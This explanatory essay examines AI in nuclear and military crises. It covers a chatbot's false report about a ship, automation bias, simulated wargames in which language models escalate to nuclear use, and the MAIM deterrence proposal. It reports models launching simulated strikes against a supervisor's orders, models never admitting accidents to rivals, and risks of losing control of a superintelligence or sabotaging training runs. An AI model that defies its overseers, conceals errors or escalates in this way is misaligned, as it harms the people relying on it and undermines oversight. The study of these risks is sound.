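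One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could even have led to human extinction. Much more would have had to go wrong for that to happen. In 1993, long before chatbots, American officials wrongly insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China protested angrily, but neither side opened fire.

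However, China had agreed to that search, and an armed boarding during a war is more dangerous. Suppose a boarding had a 10% chance of causing a firefight, a firefight had a 10% chance of starting a war between the two countries, and that war had a 10% chance of turning nuclear. The boarding would then carry a 0.1% risk of nuclear war, which is very low but slightly above the 0.09% limit for a whole year of deterrence in the earlier example.

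The analyst chose to rely on the chatbot, commanders acted on the report, and other officials caught the mistake in time. Biddle stresses that all of this happened under direct human supervision. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not have helped, because humans were in control throughout and some of them had been misinformed.

According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, nobody has publicly explained which checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation. Hindustan Times reports that the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, and some officials said AI was adding to the pressure to produce intelligence quickly.

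Even rare errors matter when a system is used heavily. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. If the total was 30 million, and only one prompt in a million led to a false report that someone acted on, there would have been 30 such reports. Most prompts probably concern budgets and emails, so the true rate may be far lower. But one source told CNN that chatbots had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

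Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots and requested a briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

### How much do people trust the machine?

The analyst's mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Psychologists have studied this bias for decades. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's output when it deserves trust.

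Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both killed people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Faults in the automated tracking and identification of aircraft contributed, as did the habit of leaving the system on automatic. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own wrong judgment.

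*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject, a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft in a fictional national security scenario. They gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be, and asked participants how much they knew about AI and had used it.

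Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, and suggests that a short introduction to AI might make some analysts worse at using it.

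The researchers defended using members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of task, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin by giving the same experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets they contacted, 236 completed it for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

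The cadets were less likely to misjudge the algorithm than the public was. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey about two years after the public, when chatbots had become far more familiar. Neither group faced anything like the stress aboard the *Vincennes*.

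Making the machine more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and its operators miss 5%, so 5 get through. If engineers cut the errors to 20, but the operators relax and miss 40%, 8 get through.

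### When automated systems react to each other

Warning systems and chatbots give people information, but other systems act on it. If two rivals both use systems that act, those systems may respond to each other before anyone understands what is happening. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists this danger, often called a "flash war", among common fears about military AI. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply and back up within about half an hour. A five-second pause in trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall, but no one has the authority to pause two opposing armies.

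In a simple model, whether a conflict grows depends on each side's rule for responding, and faster replies leave less time to correct a bad rule. Suppose each side's system answers every hostile move with one that is 20% stronger. After 20 moves, the response is about 38 times as strong as the first move. If each reply takes a day, the governments have almost three weeks to notice and change the rule, but if each takes a minute, they have only 20 minutes. If each reply is instead 20% weaker than the last, the exchange dies away, and faster replies only make it die away sooner.

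RAND researchers saw something like this in a wargame, an exercise in which people play the leaders and commanders of rival countries. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, in which the players' forces included AI and autonomous systems. According to the key findings, which DefenceTalk republished, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also turned their systems' autonomy up or down to show how committed they were.

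This use of autonomy looks like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. A commander who lets machines fire without approval has given up some control, which gives the rival a reason to back away. But in Schelling's example, a driver could threaten a hitchhiker by speeding up because the hitchhiker felt the car accelerate. A rival cannot easily see a software setting, so it may miss the signal completely or discover it only when the machines fire.

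The wargame also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This is probably because a government finds it harder to ignore the deaths of its own troops than the loss of a few drones, so having troops present makes its promise to fight more believable. For the same reason, a rival may consider shooting down a drone a minor act when the drone's owner does not.

The wargame run by Wong and colleagues is evidence that experienced people can lose control of a conflict in this way, and that they may deliberately increase the danger to send a message. A single wargame cannot show how often escalation would happen, because its result depends on who played, what scenario they received and how fast the designers allowed the machines to act. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

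Fictional scenarios are even weaker evidence. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describes an imaginary "flash war" in 2030 that begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Command software on each side classifies the other's moves as hostile and recommends or carries out stronger ones, leading to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. The early steps are plausible, but it is harder to believe that the two governments would fail to talk to each other in that time. In the story, the systems' emphasis on a fast response has pushed diplomacy aside, but sceptics would want Johnson to show that this would happen.

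The collision does show that uncrewed vessels can make signals harder to interpret. When a crewed ship rams another, the victim can assume that the captain either meant to do it or made a mistake. An uncrewed vessel may have followed an order, misread its surroundings or suffered a fault, and its owner may not know which. If a government truthfully says that its drone malfunctioned, the victim will hear the same explanation that a lying government would give.

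Governments can survive such confusion if they have time. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, and India admitted the accident two days later. A system that retaliated automatically against launches would have done so before India explained.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, is the best-known attempt to automate part of a nuclear response. The Soviet Union put it into service in 1985, and Western writers later nicknamed it the Dead Hand. Soviet planners worried especially that American missiles fired from nearby submarines might arrive before leaders could order retaliation.

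Former Soviet officers have described how the system worked, though no government has published the full design. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and ground shocks. If the sensors found them and the general staff did not answer, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. According to these accounts, Soviet officials considered a version with no humans in the final step but did not adopt it.

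Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, later argued that it made war less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the whole arsenal. The system also responded to actual explosions, whereas a satellite warning is only a prediction of them. Sunlight on clouds, which caused the false alarm of 1983, could not have triggered it.

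But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack aimed at the leadership. Perimeter also left the decision to launch to a few officers who would have known only that nuclear weapons seemed to have gone off and that nobody in Moscow was answering. A single nuclear accident that also cut communications might have looked much the same.

Perimeter is therefore a precedent for automation in general more than for AI. It followed a few fixed rules that engineers could write down and inspect, and it acted only after a disaster that would be hard to mistake. A modern system that predicted an attack from subtle patterns in troop movements and radio traffic could act earlier, but it would have neither protection.

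### Could AI make these mistakes rarer?

People have caused many false alarms and misjudgments without AI. They get tired and frightened, overlook things, and see what they expect to see. The relevant comparison for AI is with the officers and systems that militaries already have, because it would always fall short of a perfect officer.

During the war with Iran, in late February 2026, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Many people blamed AI, which the US military was using to help select targets, and the letter from Raskin and Garcia lists the strike as a case of AI misuse. But former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed humans (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Investigators later found that people had missed an analyst's note about the school and that military databases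 did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software that searched every database for such notes might have prevented the strike.

AI may still have played a part. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American army unit using the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. This saves a lot of labour, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice that a building is a school.

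The case for better warning is strong in theory. The first detector described above gives a false alarm about once every 27 years, or a 3.7% chance each year. If AI cut the rate a hundredfold, the chance would fall to 0.037%. Leaders would believe the new alarms more readily, and the table shows that they would be right to. Even if they launched on every false alarm from the new detector, it would be safer than the old one unless they had correctly dismissed at least 99% of the old one's false alarms.

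Engineers would struggle to verify that the new detector is that good. To be 95% confident that it gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in a million, they would need about three million days in a row without a false alarm, or roughly 8,200 years. They can test it on old sensor records, but those may not include the cause of the next false alarm, which could be as strange as a training tape in the wrong machine. They also have no recording of a large nuclear attack. If leaders believed the claimed false-alarm rate and the true rate was ten times higher, they would launch in error about ten times as often as they expected.

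AI might also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 10 minutes to assess the warning, and the military needs 5 to carry out an order. Leaders have 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, they have 23. But if a rival can also launch a missile from closer by that arrives in 12 minutes, they have only 5, even with the faster assessment. Johnson argues that AI will shorten the time for decisions because it speeds up military operations on both sides. That seems likely in a battle, where the faster side gains an advantage, but it is less clear for nuclear warning, where a government with secure forces gains little by responding quickly.

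The hope for steadier judgment is the hardest part of the case to assess. Software does not panic, and on the *Vincennes* it was right when the frightened crew was wrong. But steadiness helps only when the judgment is sound, and the chatbot in the ship incident was confidently wrong about the cargo.

Militaries could get many of AI's benefits by using it mainly to check whether alarms are false. A program might look for instrument faults, compare a warning with earlier false ones and list innocent explanations, but be unable to raise an alarm or recommend a launch. It would sometimes cast doubt on a real attack. A country that relies on launch on warning could then lose its missiles before launching them. A country with submarines that can retaliate days later loses much less by waiting, so it can accept software biased towards doubt.

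## What do AI models do in simulated crises?

The chatbot in the ship incident got a fact wrong, but a chatbot with all its facts right could still give a government dangerous advice. To find out what large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) might recommend, researchers have put them in charge of countries in simulated crises or asked them to advise the countries' leaders.

### Early experiments

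In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The nations could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times from each starting point and measured escalation by assigning more points to more severe actions.

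All the models escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They chose peaceful actions more often than hostile ones, but most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes one explanation, "We have it! Let's use it," from a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that companies give a chatbot before they release it.

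*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played in teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models and the experts mostly agreed overall, but differed significantly in particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did, which makes the models poor substitutes for human players.

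The models in both experiments are long obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models. Some of them launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

### Three chatbots with nuclear weapons

The most widely reported experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

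Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number to measure escalation, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The side that made the more aggressive move generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear moves also carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made the move more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

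| Share of each model's 14 games | Nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and many news outlets repeated this figure. It is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every move at or above "limited nuclear use" on Payne's scale, including two kinds of threat that involve no detonation. It is also the share of games, not moves, that reached that level. The average game had about 31 moves, so if each move had an independent 9% chance of reaching that level, 95% of games would reach it at least once.

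*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online forum post, criticises the accident rule, which could only make moves more aggressive. Accidents happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both of those wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

The accident rule does not explain why the models never backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, some purely symbolic, but no model chose one in about 650 moves, even when losing badly.

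GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. This supports Payne's warning that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another. But it doesn't show that the deadlines were responsible, because Payne used different stories for the games with deadlines, and some of those stories practically recommended a nuclear attack. One included the line "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate."

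### One crisis, turn by turn

In a scenario called Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 played against Gemini. Payne told each side that its rival was planning to overthrow its government and that losing could mean execution for its leaders. The game would end after 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory would win.

By turn 8, Gemini was writing that the nuclear threshold had been crossed, and that this changed the calculation but did not end the contest. On turn 13, when GPT-5.2 was losing territory and the deadline was approaching, it wrote that the existential framing and time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations.

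| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What it chose |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | The same |
| 18 | A nuclear threat against enemy forces, with a demand to withdraw | A full-scale conventional assault |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes | The same, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war |

GPT-5.2's threat on turn 18 did not deter Gemini. GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger actions than it took, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would order an all-out conventional effort, partly because it would fear Gemini's nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 expected Gemini to expand its nuclear attacks, and described its own strikes as a "matching move" limited to military targets. The accident then sent the missiles to the capital and other cities, and the game ended.

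The announcement on turn 19 was honest, but it could not have deterred anyone because each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved. A threat could therefore work only on a later turn, when the rival could also see whether the side that made it had followed through.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint to surprise Gemini, though he says this may not have been intentional. In the reasoning he quotes, the motives are simpler: GPT-5.2 was losing, had almost no turns left, and expected Gemini to attack.

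### Did threats deter the models?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. After any nuclear move, including a warning, the rival de-escalated 25% of the time. After nuclear use or anything higher on the scale, the rival de-escalated 18% of the time according to the main text, or 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to the appendix. The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the models' 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that".

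These figures are hard to interpret because Payne does not say how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. A rate of 10% would mean that threats made de-escalation much more likely, while a rate of 40% would mean that they made it less likely.

Payne also counts a threat as a failure if the rival carries on as before. But the threat "if you use nuclear weapons, so will I" succeeds if the rival keeps fighting without using them. His measure is better suited to threats meant to make a rival retreat, which are usually harder to make work.

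The games also lacked a usable second-strike capability. All three games that reached all-out nuclear war ended immediately, so the victim could not retaliate. Mutual destruction required both sides to launch on the same turn, which never happened. In the earlier model of surprise attack, striking first carried a penalty of 40 even when forces were exposed. Without that penalty, striking would be worth −70*p* and waiting −100*p*, so the slightest suspicion of an attack would justify striking first. The models did not see Payne's scoring formula, but they could see how much territory each move had won.

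Payne also draws a lesson about credibility from the games in which models played themselves, but the evidence is weak because Claude and GPT-5.2 each played only one such game, in different scenarios. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, fought a nuclear war that was over in seven turns. Payne calls this a "credibility trap", in which believing each other's threats speeds up a conflict. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

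The way the models handled accidents is more worrying. Payne's instructions prompted them to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none ever told its rival. India, by contrast, admitted in 2022 that it had launched a missile by accident. Rivals in the games usually took accidents for deliberate aggression.

### Why did they escalate?

One explanation is that the models learned to escalate from what people write about nuclear war. Panda and Reddie point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that the classic texts are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them, and they express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn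 the exaggeration but not the doubts.

This is plausible, but it does not explain why the same model is restrained in one game and aggressive in the next. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the difference comes from how the games are designed. Their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) presents a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The two sides avoided war, even when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

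League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Still, being told to win is an obvious reason for a player to fight. Payne's games also had winners, and the only way to win was to gain territory. Both explanations may be partly true, since a goal could determine whether a model tries to coerce its rival, and the model could draw its methods from its training texts.

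A model may sometimes just be repeating history. When League and Dawson ran wargames set in the Napoleonic era, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened in the game. A model playing a Cold War superpower might similarly be repeating Cold War strategy.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. This may be because Japanese writers say more about the victims of nuclear weapons, or because models generally behave differently in the two languages.

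Payne did not test whether the models could tell they were in a game, but GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it treated the crisis as one, since it wrote about turns and called territory "the only victory metric". A model that recognises a game might use nuclear weapons freely because nobody will die, or it might be unusually careful because it takes the game for a safety test. Human players don't face real stakes either, and League and Dawson say that wargames push people to act more than they would in reality, so it is important to give people the same scenarios. Payne did not do this, and *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an online critique, criticises the omission.

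### What would a model tell a real government?

Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of those decisions. Governments are more likely to use models as advisers, so the most relevant evidence comes from asking models for advice.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by researchers at CSIS, a think tank in Washington, found that models differed widely in their foreign policy recommendations and gave different countries different advice. CSIS has since worked with Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, on a larger study of nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put every version to eight models five times,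 which produced about 380,000 answers.

Half of the scenarios were crises, in which the model had to recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, and the share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

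These rates are far lower than Payne's headline figure, but Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to single questions, with no rival to respond and no game to win. Their results are closer to what an official would see after typing a question into a chatbot.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until a model recommended one. A model that recommends one 20% of the time has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five tries.

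This inconsistency is the finding most relevant to real advisers, because it does not depend on how realistic the scenarios are. An adviser is unreliable if its answer changes when nothing else has. But consistent models are not necessarily restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often. Human advisers might be inconsistent too, but Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their study can't show whether the models are worse.

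Dramatic wording had less effect than Payne's results might suggest. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

Changing the country had a larger effect. The models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but only 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A good adviser should take such policies into account, but an official who used a model to predict a rival's behaviour might get a stereotype instead of a sound prediction.

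The limited choice of answers also affected the results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 19% of crisis answers, often suggesting a combination instead, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, where the only choices had been to cooperate or not, they rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. A refusal to cooperate in the main test may therefore have meant only that the model had no way to set conditions.

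Payne's results are less useful for predicting what an AI adviser would say, because the share of games with nuclear use and the share of threats that worked both depend on his rules. Comparing GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline is more useful, since real crises have deadlines, which an official under pressure might describe in alarming terms. The difference is a good reason to test an adviser under time pressure before relying on it, though Payne's games can't show how much a deadline would change its advice.

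Any such test would have to use the government's own system. Jensen and colleagues tested models with short, standard instructions, and warn that a system with different instructions, documents and software tools may behave differently. The test would also have to include the people who read the advice, because a model that suggests a nuclear threat in one answer out of five is much more dangerous if those people tend to accept its suggestions.

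## Could states deter each other from racing to superintelligence?

Governments may also fight over who builds the strongest AI. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. China and Russia could attack an American AI project, whereas Germany and Japan had no way to attack the original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

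Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from this difference. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argued that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could keep every state from trying.

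### Why a rival's project looks like a threat

A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think such a state might even be able to undermine nuclear deterrence and destroy its rivals, and that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Fearon's arguments about submarines and untested first strikes suggest that disarming Russia would be much harder than Hendrycks and Khoja imply. But Russian leaders would have to judge weapons that nobody had yet invented, and they might not want to risk their country's survival on Fearon being right.

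The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the gap could widen suddenly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. If a recursion made research 20 times faster, a six-month lead would amount to ten years of progress at the old pace.

A recursion could also go wrong. Humans would oversee very little of the work, so the developers might lose control of the resulting superintelligence, endangering other countries as well as their own. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails, and even the developer's allies have reason to fear its failure.

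Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, so Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats their argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop rivals from racing. There is good evidence that countries could do this. Advanced AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

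But the ability to sabotage a project deters rivals only if they hold back because of it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, instead sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, with only financial and physical constraints on either. His account and the MAIM account could both be right if governments can sabotage each other's projects but don't yet think any project is dangerous enough to justify it.

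### From spying to missile strikes

Under MAIM, a state would start by spying on its rivals' AI projects. If it found something alarming, it could sabotage the project covertly, for instance by having an insider corrupt a training run so that the AI performed worse than expected. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres or threaten things the rival values outside of AI.

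Governments have shown that they will sabotage a weapons programme that frightens them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. These precedents are weaker evidence of whether China would attack a prized American AI project in peacetime, or the United States a Chinese one, when the victim could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

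A threat of sabotage also needs a red line, an activity that would trigger the sabotage. Barnett and Scher say rivals must be able to monitor the activity, states must tell each other where the line is, and crossing it must correspond to something they want to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the red line and reject "AGI" as too vague. Hendrycks told Lawfare that the definition of AGI keeps changing.

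Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can be vague. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. But the generals' statements do show that governments sometimes choose to be vague.

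### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through superintelligence |
| Threat | Destroying the attacker's country | Disabling the AI project, and its data centres if necessary |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What a state must observe | That an attack has happened, and who launched it | How close a rival's research is to superintelligence |
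| If deterrence fails | Nuclear war | Sabotage, which may stop the project or start a war; if it does neither, one state may dominate or everyone may lose control |

The biggest difference is timing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why with a simple model of a nuclear first strike. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage if the enemy can retaliate, and *I* is the loss from the attempt itself. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. The prize must be worth more than about 122 if the strike has a 90% chance of working, and more than 9,100 if the chance is 10%.

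The loser of a race to superintelligence has no second strike, because a winner that controls its AI dominates everyone. If the winner loses control, its rivals suffer as well. A racing state still has to fear losing control, but its rivals can't add to that fear by threatening to retaliate later, so they have to stop the project before it is finished.

MAIM is therefore closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment, despite its name. The racing state gives up because it expects to fail. Hendrycks and Khoja call attacking a rival's project preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Deterrence theorists would usually call an attack on a project that is still a year from completion preventive rather than preemptive.

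A practical advantage of denial is that the saboteur may not need to identify itself. A developer that expects somebody to wreck its training run has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who did it. But MAIM requires states to observe their rivals' AI development, which is much harder to see than a missile launch. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that experts often misjudge what it can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this difficulty as an objection to MAIM as a whole.

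### When would a state carry out the threat?

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it would be better off carrying it out. That is the case when

*w* · *s* · *L* > *c* + *e* · *E*

Here *w* is the chance that the project brings disaster for the rival, *s* is the chance that sabotage stops it, and *L* is the loss averted. The direct cost of the sabotage is *c*, the chance that it leads to escalation is *e*, and the resulting loss is *E*.

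Suppose *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100, *c* is 1, *e* is 0.05 and *E* is 300, because a war could be even worse than being dominated. The right-hand side is then 16, and the threat of sabotage is credible only if the rival puts the chance of disaster above 32%. At 20%, sabotage reduces the rival's expected loss by only 10, so the threat is not credible. At 60%, it reduces the expected loss by 30, which is enough to make the threat credible.

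A rival may have reason to sabotage an AI project that an ally would tolerate. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of producing a superintelligence, and the developer would then have a 40% chance of losing control of it. An ally that fears only the loss of control faces a 20% chance of disaster, which in this example is too low to justify sabotage. A rival that also expects to be dominated by the developer if the AI stays under control faces a 50% chance, which is high enough. If the developer could convince its rival that it would not use the AI for domination, the rival's estimate would fall towards 20%.

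The same calculation explains why MAIM has a ladder. The figures below are again invented, with *L* at 100 and *E* at 300.

| Response | Chance it works | Direct cost | Chance of escalation | Pays if chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 0.5 | 1% | 18% |
| Cyberattack | 50% | 1 | 5% | 32% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 4 | 20% | 80% |

With these numbers, covert sabotage is the best choice when the chance of disaster is between about 18% and 42%, and a cyberattack is best above that. A missile strike is never the best choice while a cyberattack is available. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that better security and surveillance could rule out covert sabotage and cyberattacks. The threat would then not be credible until the chance of disaster reached 80%, and a state that acted would have to start with missiles.

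### A window that opens and closes

The chance of disaster probably rises as a project gets closer to superintelligence. The chance of stopping the project probably falls, because its developers improve security, copy the AI to more places, and eventually have a very capable AI to help defend it. Suppose a cyberattack costs 16 in total, as before.

| Stage of the project | Chance of disaster | Chance sabotage works | Average loss averted | Threat |
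|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | 10% | 70% | 7 | Empty |
| AI starts to automate AI research | 40% | 50% | 20 | Credible |
| Recursion well under way | 70% | 30% | 21 | Credible |
| Superintelligence almost finished | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | Empty |

A threat that is empty at the first stage fits Ferguson's description of unrestrained races. It also gives a developer a reason to rush through the middle stages or hide them.

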